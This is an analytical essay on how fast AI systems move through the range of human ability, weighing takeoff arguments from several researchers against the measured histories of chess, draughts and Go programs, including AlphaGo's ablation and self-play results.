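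This argument works only if the slow rate comes from the design. If the subskill is hard to improve in any system, the balanced AI will be slow at it too. If one subskill improved by 10 points a year and the other by 2, both AIs would climb at 2 points a year once the slow subskill was their weaker one, and the balanced AI would only have a head start.

*Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (Toner, 2025) gives reasons to expect AI's skills to keep improving at unequal rates. AI companies can train models intensively on mathematics and code because computers can check the answers, but nobody has a quick way to score a business strategy. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages university grants relies on knowledge that is harder to give a model, such as which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. AI also does worse when opponents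 try to trick it and when the work is physical, such as when a chemist builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another.

Some of these obstacles would slow a human-like learner as well. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) describes research by Shanteau on which professions produce real expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters get quick, clear feedback and perform well, while intelligence analysts, who may never find out whether they were right, perform badly. So where poor feedback holds AI back, human experts may also be easier to beat. A human-like design would have a clearer advantage in work such as managing grants, where people learn unwritten rules on the job from a few examples.

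The claim also holds if a human-like design lets one improvement raise every subskill at once. Suppose the balanced AI's subskills share a mechanism, so that 20 points of effort raise both by 20, while the uneven AI's developers must improve each subskill separately. The balanced AI then reaches expert level in two years instead of four. The uneven AI climbs just as fast while all the effort goes into its one weak subskill, but half as fast once its subskills are level. If it had five weak subskills, it would gain only 4 points a year.

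However, a shared mechanism is different from an even skill profile. If one improvement also raised both of the uneven AI's subskills by 20 points, the two systems would again climb at the same speed.

### A few abilities behind most tasks

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects most tasks to share a few underlying abilities. He was replying in the Alignment Newsletter to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, none of them very general, that researchers will have to find one by one. Shah thinks a few factors, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn a great many tasks quickly, and that almost every task requires near-human levels of these factors. He expects AI to "suddenly" begin to beat people at many tasks once it reaches those levels.

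Suppose 100 tasks all depend on one factor, and the level needed to beat people ranges evenly from 95 to 105. An AI that starts at 50 and gains 5 points a year would beat people at none of the tasks for nine years, at half by year 10 and at all by year 11. If each task needed its own tool instead, and researchers found two tools a year, beating people at all 100 would take fifty years.

The factor rises by 5 points every year, so only the number of tasks at which AI beats people jumps. Shah dislikes that measure because it barely registers progress until AI is near human level. Shah also thinks a gradual takeoff is much more likely than a sudden one. The argument explains why AI might overtake people on many tasks within a short time, but it gives no reason to expect AI to improve faster at any one of them.

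It doesn't favour balanced systems either. Suppose almost every task requires both reasoning and memory for recent events, and an AI scores 140 on reasoning and 20 on memory. It will lose to people at almost everything until its memory reaches 100, and then beat them at almost everything.

Hanson and Shah do agree that culture is important. Hanson cites research suggesting that humans differ from other animals less in raw intelligence than in their ability to learn from one another. If so, a design that copied a single brain but learned poorly from other people would lack much of what makes humans capable.

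### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it, expects a much more dramatic change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that brains contain a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't yet discovered and that language models lack. On this view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Byrnes thinks language models could never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

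Byrnes thinks very little work will separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models. He expects the gap to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run goes all the way to superintelligence. He also thinks training a system of human ability might take only one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.

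The climb would be short, according to Byrnes, because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to figure things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not. Anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from doing impressive work. Once it understood the world as well as people do, developers could give it more neurons, speed it up, improve its motivation and make many copies of it.

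The argument's claim of a ceiling is open to doubt, because language models don't learn only by imitation. AI companies also train them on the kind of checkable problems that Toner describes, and a model trained this way could find solutions that no person has written down. Byrnes doesn't expect this training to lead to superintelligence, but gives no argument for that belief in the essay.

Byrnes also starts timing the climb late, when brain-like AI first does impressive things that language models can't. That starting point rises as language models improve. If it is at or above expert level, the system will already have crossed the human range, perhaps slowly and with few people watching. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before that point, so the claim is mainly about a fast climb beyond expert level.

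A simple core might arrive in stages. One commenter argued that evolution works by small steps that must each be useful, so the brain's method probably combines many innovations, perhaps twenty, each of which would make an AI somewhat smarter. Another replied that steam engines also developed through cruder working versions, yet someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. AI Impacts adds that society has invented many simple things, and that few inventions of any kind have caused a large jump in progress.

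Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how much the new kind of AI would have to differ from today's. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the design behind language models from 2017. A brain-like AI would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The more it shared with language models, the more of their hardware, tools and expertise its developers could use, even for early versions that worked badly.

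### How much computation separates experts from superhuman AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed comment on Byrnes's essay. He agreed that AI could become much more capable than humans, but expected any new kind of AI to take some time to get through the range of human ability. Even a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching their present level took many years of research.

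Byrnes challenged supporters of a slow takeoff to name the missing ingredient that would hold the system back. It couldn't be something easy to add, like more copies or more speed, because developers would already have added it. Greenblatt answered that the missing ingredient was efficiency. To match top experts, the first brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, though they would already beat those experts at some specific tasks. Closing that gap would require a series of improvements, and the supply of computer chips would limit progress in the meantime. Greenblatt expected someone with a large computing cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

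Greenblatt estimated the speed of the climb using AlphaZero, which Byrnes had offered as an analogy. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without human examples. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its close relative AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best. That was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations among Go players for a little less than three times the computation. Greenblatt warned that comparing moments within one run can make progress look too fast, and settled on a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation.

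Greenblatt placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. Closing that gap of 5.5 would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation, which he called very small in some ways but "not that small". He expected AI in general to gain less from added computation. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the gain at around 1.2 standard deviations among people in a profession for each tenfold increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Greenblatt could also imagine the gain rising to between 4 and 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, in which case AI would pass through the human range within months or perhaps weeks.

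Converting Grace's Elo figures to the same scale shows how much depends on these estimates.

| System and source | Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed to gain 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Grace | 0.35–0.7 | more than 70 million times |
| AI at the level of top professionals, Redwood Research | 1.2 | about 38,000 times |
| AlphaZero, Greenblatt's comment | 2–4 | about 24–560 times |
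| Enlarged human brain, Grace | 3.5 | about 38 times |
| Possible future AI, Greenblatt's comment | 4–6 | about 8–24 times |

The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation represents a different range of skill among Go players, chess players and professionals, and a larger brain is not the same as more training. Greenblatt's guess for a brain ten times as large, about 4 standard deviations of IQ, is close to the value from Grace's estimate for chess. AlphaZero's returns are similar, although nobody designed it to work like a brain. Steep returns to computation therefore don't seem to require a human-like design, and chess programs may have climbed slowly more because of the methods they used.

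Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about whether imitation would make progress more gradual. Greenblatt expected developers to train brain-like AI partly on human examples, so that useful but weaker versions would appear earlier. Byrnes replied that this could interfere with learning. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would get in the way. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from others, whatever one calls it, and that this alone would make progress more continuous. Another commenter suggested that such learning might slow down near human level in a brain-like system too.

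### When the last weakness disappears

An uneven system might make the larger leap. If each subskill gains 10 points a year, the uneven AI in the earlier example reaches expert level in year 8, when its stronger subskill is at 220. The balanced AI reaches it four years earlier, with 100 on each subskill. The uneven AI's extra strength doesn't help on tasks that the weaker subskill strictly limits, but it would help on tasks where strengths can offset weaknesses and on those that mainly need the stronger subskill.

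AI Impacts considers a similar argument about replacing people. A machine can take over a job only when it is good enough at every part, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly become safer when the cars come into use. Similar sudden improvements could happen across many jobs when AI reaches human level overall.

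AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a large jump in progress. New machines have often replaced older ways of working, but large jumps have been rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this isn't always possible. A human driver can't use a computer's quick reactions, so that strength stays unused until the computer can drive safely by itself.

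In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicts that AI and people will remain hard to compare for a long time after AI can do most remote work better than the median worker, perhaps for longer than it takes AI to reach that point. A model that performs half as well as people on a job is probably better than they are at some of the skills involved and much worse at others, and making it larger will improve those skills by different amounts. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored above the median on 20 exams for advanced high-school students but could not recognise that it had lost a game of tic-tac-toe. That example is old, but Barak attributes the unevenness to how models learn, from far more text than anyone could read, and expects some of it to last.

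Barak also predicts a gradual climb. In 2023, capability appeared to grow with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, and Barak compares the difference between them to the difference between a college student and a high-school student. Individual skills sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, but a job needs many skills, and Barak argues that their average rises more smoothly.

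This smoothing depends on averaging. Suppose a job needs five skills, and a model acquires them one after another, each during a tenfold increase in computation. The average score then rises steadily over a 100,000-fold increase. If the weakest skill sets the score instead, the score stays at zero through the first four tenfold increases and rises to full marks during the fifth.

Sotala gives a reason to think human and machine experts may differ less than their scores suggest. Human experts learn to pick out the few cues that matter in a situation, and machine learning also rewards a system for finding the smallest set of cues that predicts well, so both may end up with similar ideas about a task. But similar ideas don't guarantee similar strengths. A chess engine and a grandmaster can both treat an exposed king as a danger, even though the engine checks millions of positions and the grandmaster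 only a handful.

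## Chess and draughts engines

Chess has the longest measured record of machines crossing the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the first complete chess program played at an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level. The rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The crossing ended in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated programs by having them play one another. The highest human rating until then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014, probably with some help from chess engines, since top players learn from them.

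IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws, but six games are too few to show that it was the stronger player. If Kasparov had won one of the two games he lost, he would have won the match by the same margin. Deep Blue was also a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, as *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) notes. The Swedish association tested programs on ordinary computers, and the best was rated only 2418 at the end of 1997.

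### The pace near grandmaster level

The Swedish list covers 1984 to 2023, so it can show whether progress slowed as programs approached 2500, the rating a player needs for the grandmaster title. The first row of the table adds Moravec's figure for 1957.

| Years | Rating of the leading program | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–1989 | 1631 to 2027 | 79 |
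| 1989–1997 | 2027 to 2418 | 49 |
| 1997–2005 | 2418 to 2808 | 49 |
| 2005–2013 | 2808 to 3241 | 54 |
| 2013–2021 | 3241 to 3578 | 42 |
| 2021–2023 | 3578 to 3586 | 4 |

The top chess program's rating rose by close to 50 points a year for more than thirty years, as programs went from strong amateur level to far above every human. The yearly gain did not fall near grandmaster level or rise much after it. Programs passed 2500 in 1999, and the leading program gained 68 points a year from 1997 to 2002.

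Progress slowed just below the world champion's level. From 2002 to 2005 the leading rating rose only from 2759 to 2808, or 16 points a year. A longer pause came far above the human range, when the leading rating slipped from 3238 to 3221 between 2008 and 2012. The association kept the same test computer throughout each pause, so the lack of faster hardware is a more likely cause than a barrier at human level.

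Chess programs improved without a lasting slowdown, so the decades they spent in the human range mainly reflect how wide that range is. The steady pace is also evidence against a weak subskill that began to limit overall play near expert level, since that should have slowed progress. It doesn't rule out a weak subskill that programmers kept improving along with the rest.

### Ratings of engines and people

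In November 2026 the leading engine was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop. Pohl (2026), who tests engines against one another, rates version 19 at 3905 and the newest development version at 3920. Subtracting Carlsen's record rating of 2882 from these engine ratings isn't valid. If it were, the gap of 1,038 points to the development version would mean that Carlsen at his best could expect one draw in about 200 games and no wins, but nobody has checked this.

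Elo ratings measure gaps between players who have met each other or have opponents in common. The Swedish association tied its list to human ratings in 2000 by having programs play people. The last major match between a leading player and a computer was in 2006, so later engines' ratings come almost entirely from games against other engines. Someone also has to choose each list's starting level. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist.

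The same program can therefore have very different ratings. Stockfish 18 has 3875 points on Pohl's list, but between 3553 and 3665 in the Computer Chess Index (2026), depending on how much time it gets. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 points in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. Even the gap between two versions depends on the test. Stockfish's developers found version 19 up to 44 points stronger than version 18, while Pohl found a gain of 30.

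Handicaps make it possible to compare engines with people without a shared rating scale. In 2020, the Stockfish team estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would play evenly with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. That same year, the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. Both comparisons put engines far above people, but neither measures the gap in Elo points.

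Draws make progress at the top harder to measure. Pohl starts games from unbalanced openings to avoid draws, yet 63% of his 39,000 games with Stockfish 19 were still drawn. If two engines almost never lose from the normal starting position, a large improvement in one will barely change the score. This may partly explain the near-standstill on the Swedish list after 2021. The Computer Chess Index shows a gain of 73 to 152 points between Stockfish 13 (February 2021) and Stockfish 16 (June 2023). Pohl's tests show another 94 points from version 16 to version 19, or about 29 a year.

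### Draughts

Draughts programs eventually reached the level of the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first program to 1951 and beginner-level play to around 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Progress from beginner level to Tinsley's level therefore took about 38 years, though AI Impacts found conflicting accounts and considers the dates somewhat unreliable. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so it had matched the best human by 1994 but may not have surpassed him.

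In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team "weakly solved" draughts, which means they found a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. No later program can beat that play. A program could still improve at beating weaker players, because the solution doesn't cover every position that their mistakes might lead to.

These few dates can't show whether progress slowed near expert level, because there are no ratings between them. They do show that a game can leave little room above the best human. Thirteen years after Tinsley's six draws, a proof established that perfect play in draughts guarantees only a draw.

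### Hardware and software

Testing programs on the same computer for years at a time shows part of what better software contributed. Between 2001 and 2021, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 869 points, and the association changed the computer used for the leading programs only twice. Of those points, 526 (61%) came while the computer stayed the same, so they must be due to better software. The other 343 came in the two years when the computer changed. The leading programs also changed in those years, so these figures don't separate the effects of hardware and software.

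Of those 343 points, 303 came in 2008, when the association moved to a processor with four cores and twice the clock speed. That is about three doublings, which would add 90 to 180 points at Grace's rate of 30 to 60 per doubling. The new leader, Deep Rybka 3, was probably also a much better program than its predecessor.

The balance before 2001 is harder to establish, because almost every new leader ran on faster hardware. Clock speeds rose from 4 megahertz in 1984 to 1,200 in 2001. Deep Blue shows how much hardware could contribute. It beat the world champion nine years before a program on an ordinary computer passed his rating on the Swedish list. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) attributes the victory largely to the machine's ability to calculate 200 million moves a second.

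More recent software gains are clearer because the Computer Chess Index tests each version of Stockfish on the same processor. With eight seconds per side and a small addition for each move, version 18 is 521 points stronger than version 8, which came out in 2016. With nearly two and a half minutes per side, the gain is 356 points.

### Strengths and weaknesses in 1997

Chess draws on at least four subskills. Calculation means working out where particular moves by each side lead. Positional judgement means assessing a position without calculating to the end, for example by noticing that a king is exposed. Long-term planning means pursuing advantages that may take twenty moves to matter. Endgame play means turning a small advantage into a win when few pieces are left, which requires precision.

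Engines of the 1990s were superb at calculation. They searched a tree of moves and replies to a certain depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula that counted pieces and added rough values for control of the centre, king safety, pawn structure and similar factors. This was a crude substitute for a grandmaster's positional judgement. Long plans were a worse problem, because a threat beyond the search depth did not affect the engine's choice of move. An engine that searched ten moves and replies ahead could fail to prevent a plan that would succeed after fifteen.

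Engines had both strengths and weaknesses in endgames. With fewer pieces there are fewer possible moves, so an engine could search further ahead, and tables of solved positions gave it perfect play once very few pieces remained. But its search could still stop before the move on which a pawn reached the far side of the board and became a queen.

Players using anti-computer tactics tried to steer games towards these weaknesses. They kept the position closed and complicated, avoided exchanging pieces, and built up an advantage slowly. They could also play unusual opening moves to take the engine out of its library of prepared openings. Short traps were useless because the engine would calculate its way out.

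In 1997, Kasparov tried to exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses by choosing quiet and unusual openings, but this backfired because the openings did not suit his own style and he gave up some of his strengths. Deep Blue's enormous strength in calculation also made up for several weaknesses, since it looked far enough ahead to handle by calculation some of what a person would handle by judgement. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov described its play as brute number-crunching, without the human creativity and intuition that people had once expected from a chess computer.

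The weaknesses remained in 2002, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. Kramnik won the second and third games with slow, conservative play. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which is risky against an engine that defends by exact calculation. An opponent can make an engine's weak subskill matter more by choosing positions that depend on it, but has to avoid mistakes for the whole game to benefit.

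### Correspondence chess

More thinking time changes which subskills matter. In correspondence chess, players may take days over a move, so they can check their plans for mistakes that would lose a faster game. Extra time helps an engine less, because the number of positions to examine multiplies with each move it looks ahead.

The chess computer Hydra played under both conditions at about the same time. It had the processing power of more than 200 ordinary computers and calculated 200 million positions a second, according to ChessBase's *Adams can beat Hydra*, while the British grandmaster Michael Adams calculated about two. In June 2005 Hydra beat Adams, then the world number seven, 5.5 to 0.5 (ChessBase, 2005). But an earlier version had just lost two games to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, in a six-month contest. Nickel won 2.5 to 0.5, according to the player profile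 *Arno Nickel*.

Nickel explained in *Hydra*, in his notes to one of these games, that he had chosen the French Defence, an opening he rarely played, partly for its strategic character. Before the London match, he told Lutzenberger in *Adams can beat Hydra!* that Adams could win. That prediction was badly wrong, but in the same interview Nickel called correspondence and over-the-board chess two extremely different disciplines, and the two results support that distinction.

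Two things weaken this evidence. The international correspondence federation does not forbid players to use engines, so Nickel's success may show what a person could add to an engine rather than what a person could do alone. Nickel also did worse in another correspondence match, reporting in *Das Fernschach lebt* that six anonymous engines were leading him 3.5 to 1.5 with one game unfinished. Long thinking time exposed weaknesses in some engines, but it didn't guarantee that a strong correspondence player could exploit them.

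By August 2015 correspondence players were discussing draws as a problem for the game, as the articles listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Arno Nickel* show. Draws would be common once people had little to add to their engines, but also if both players were adding a great deal, so frequent draws alone don't show when people stopped contributing.

### Teams of people and engines

Comparing a team of a person and an engine with the same engine alone is a more direct measurement. If the team plays better, the person still does some part of the work better than the engine. This resembles letting a human expert take over an AI's weakest subskill and measuring how much overall performance improves.

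Kasparov introduced human-engine teams in 1998, in a match with Veselin Topalov in which both players consulted engines. From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help. Two amateurs who were good at using chess software won the first, surprising people who had expected grandmasters to win. So people contributed partly through their skill in running engines, such as deciding which lines to give more computing time. If a team does better than an engine alone, that doesn't prove the engine's chess judgement is below human level.

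*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves in those tournaments with the moves of engines playing by themselves in the same years. Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, was used to evaluate both. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors. One reason may be that people occasionally make bad mistakes that an engine would not.

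The best evidence about a later period comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 participants. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. That score of 56% corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points, roughly what engines gained in a single year at that time. If both sides had been equally strong, one of them would still have led by this much by chance about 7% of the time.

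The teams' advantage depended on the opening. Of their 24 wins, 20 came with the white pieces, and Nickel concluded that their advantage almost vanished when they gained no edge in the opening. It also depended on the opponent's equipment. A private engine on powerful hardware tied the teams over 30 games, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Against the other engines, the teams scored 58%.

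Nickel credited people with choosing promising strategies, exploiting known weaknesses of particular engines and comparing the suggestions of several programs. In one game that shows the value of comparison, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but he trusted several engines that rated the position as drawn. The win depended on sacrificing a rook for an advantage that appeared about ten moves later. In later tests, Stockfish found the move after three minutes, while Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rate it slightly above the alternatives. Günes's opponent saw the danger during the game because he was running a third engine, Komodo.

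People also made mistakes that hurt their teams. Molina, who took part in the tournament, thought the play was of the highest quality about 95% of the time, but that blunders and missed games in the rest strongly affected the results (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). The 40 points are therefore people's net contribution after their mistakes, and the benefit from better judgement alone may have been larger.

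The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a team of humans and engines led by Anson Williams won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29. In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best team came third. This suggests that the human advantage disappeared between 2014 and 2017, although one tournament isn't enough to be sure. The Algorithmic Bridge puts the end of the advantage at about 2020, the last year of the range that the writer Gwern had given earlier (2011 to 2020). In *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern says that centaurs, as these teams are often called, were useful in chess for barely a decade.

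Even when human help still had some value, it could not make up for an outdated engine. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster who had the older engine Rybka to help him describes his one-sided loss to Stockfish.

On these dates, engines played better than the best human for at least eight years while human help could still improve the engines' play. This is inconsistent with the strict weakest-link rule if any of that help came from better chess judgement, because an engine's overall level would then have stayed below the human level until its last weak subskill caught up. The improvement was small, which also suggests that engines could largely make up for whatever they lacked.

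The later history of positional judgement supports the same conclusion. In 2020 Stockfish 12 began to assess positions with a neural network, which learns from examples, and became about 130 Elo points stronger, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In the Computer Chess Index, the gain is 168 points at the shortest time limit and only 90 at the longest. If poor judgement had been the bottleneck, better judgement should have helped more when the engine had more time to calculate. It helped less, as we would expect if calculation can replace judgement. But draws also become more common as play improves, which could have reduced the measured gain at the longer limit.

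### Positions that engines misjudge

Some weaknesses outlasted the human teams. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. Black can move the king back and forth until the game ends in a draw. Someone who has just learned the rules can understand this, yet Stockfish rated the position as clearly winning for White. The rating changed only when the search came close enough to a draw under the fifty-move rule (fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move). Leela, an engine that relies more heavily on a neural network, did no better on such positions.

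In chess, a fortress is a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through. One commenter on the essay explained why programmers had not fixed Stockfish's failure to recognise fortresses. Every change to Stockfish must pass a test in which versions of the program play each other, and recognising fortresses had not won enough extra points to justify more complicated code. The commenter thought a slightly weaker version that recognises them would be easy to make. The essay's author agreed that a fix was probably possible but saw a deeper flaw, since engines also fail on some composed puzzles that last a couple of hundred moves, even though people can follow the solutions because every move is forced.

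The weakness has since shrunk. Stockfish's developers announced in January 2026 that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. The improvement came from general changes to the search, and they didn't claim the problem was gone.

Blocked positions are the clearest evidence in chess against the strict weakest-link rule. If the lowest subskill set the overall level, an engine that judged fortresses worse than a beginner would play like a beginner. Blocked positions are much weaker evidence against softer versions of the rule. If an engine is a tenth as good as an expert at judging fortresses, and that subskill has a weight of one in a thousand, an elasticity of 0.5 puts the cap at a hundred times expert level.

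The weight is small partly because people can rarely force a strong engine into a fortress before losing to its calculation. Tests between engines may make it look even smaller, since an opponent with the same weakness won't play for fortresses. A weakness matters far more once people find a reliable way to exploit it, as they later did against Go programs that were otherwise superhuman.

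## Go programs trained with and without human games

Go programs moved through the range of human skill less steadily than chess programs did. They spent decades below professional level, then passed the best players within about two years of first beating a professional. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

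In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The 1987 estimate is rough because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, so programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating top professionals within months. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in October 2015. Fan won two of five informal games with less thinking time. Five months later, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In January 2017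 its successor, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A player who wins 95% of such games has less than a 5% chance of a streak that long.

Most of the ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero. In self-play, a program learns from games against itself.

| Program | Date | What it learned from | Elo rating |
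|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | Human games | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Self-play only | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained about 600 rating points in the five months before its match with Lee, as much as chess programs gained in twelve years, and another 1,100 in the ten months after. It gained more than 110 points a month both before and after it beat one of the world's best players, so these figures show no slowdown at the top of the human range. But the ratings of the last two versions come from games between programs, which can exaggerate differences. DeepMind included the matches against Fan and Lee in its calculations to keep AlphaGo's ratings from being unrealistically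 high.

### What earlier programs lacked

Chess engines search ahead and score the resulting positions, which is harder to do in Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. The search has to stop long before the end of the game, so the program must estimate who is winning. Counting pieces gives a rough estimate in chess, but Go has no equally simple measure, and many researchers believed that evaluating positions well was out of reach.

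Programs before AlphaGo avoided the problem by using rollouts. They played many fast, partly random games from the position being evaluated to the end and counted how often each side won. Combining rollouts with a search that spent more time on promising moves brought these programs to strong amateur level.

AlphaGo added two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves to examine, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. When the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised their results and judged new positions badly. The team instead trained it on one position from each of millions of games that AlphaGo played against itself. So even the first AlphaGo's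 value network learned from self-play, although the program playing those games had started by imitating people.

AlphaGo needed far less calculation because its suggestions and judgement were better. Against Fan, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues call this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play".

### A removed bottleneck or a new method

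The sudden leap could have happened because poor judgement was the weakest subskill and the value network fixed it, but it is equally consistent with a new method improving several subskills at once. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed help distinguish between these explanations. Each version ran on a single machine with at most five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
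| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Without either network | 1,457 |

Even without the value network, AlphaGo was almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. Removing the value network made AlphaGo 474 points weaker, compared with 713 for rollouts, the old way of judging positions, and 813 for the policy network. The value network, the new way of judging positions, therefore mattered least of the three, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it alone removed the bottleneck.

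The same figures allow a test of how the subskills combine. Compared with the version that has neither network, adding the value network alone gains 620 points and adding the policy network alone gains 959. Under the strict weakest-link rule, at most one network could have helped on its own, because only one subskill can be the weakest. Adding both gains 1,433 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. Elo gains that nearly add up are roughly what we would expect if overall strength were a geometric mean of the subskills, in which case a weak subskill would not set a cap.

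However, neither network corresponds neatly to one subskill. When the policy network suggests good moves, the search can follow the important ones further, which also improves its judgement. The policy network may therefore have indirectly relieved the same bottleneck. Even so, the change of method explains more of the leap than fixing one part does, because networks that learned from examples took over two jobs that programmers had previously handled with much simpler rules.

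The new method also continued to produce gains beyond human level. DeepMind found that a newer network design added over 600 points to the 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also needed no rollouts. Without any search, playing the move its network rated highest, it reached 3,055 points, almost as many as the complete program that beat Fan. The 2016 policy network reached 1,517 on its own.

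### Learning from people and from self-play

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go, and the program started by playing random moves. For each move it ran a search guided by its network, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better games for training.

To see what human examples contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human players' moves. The program using this network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. DeepMind reports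 that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, with no sign of a barrier at the limit of human knowledge.

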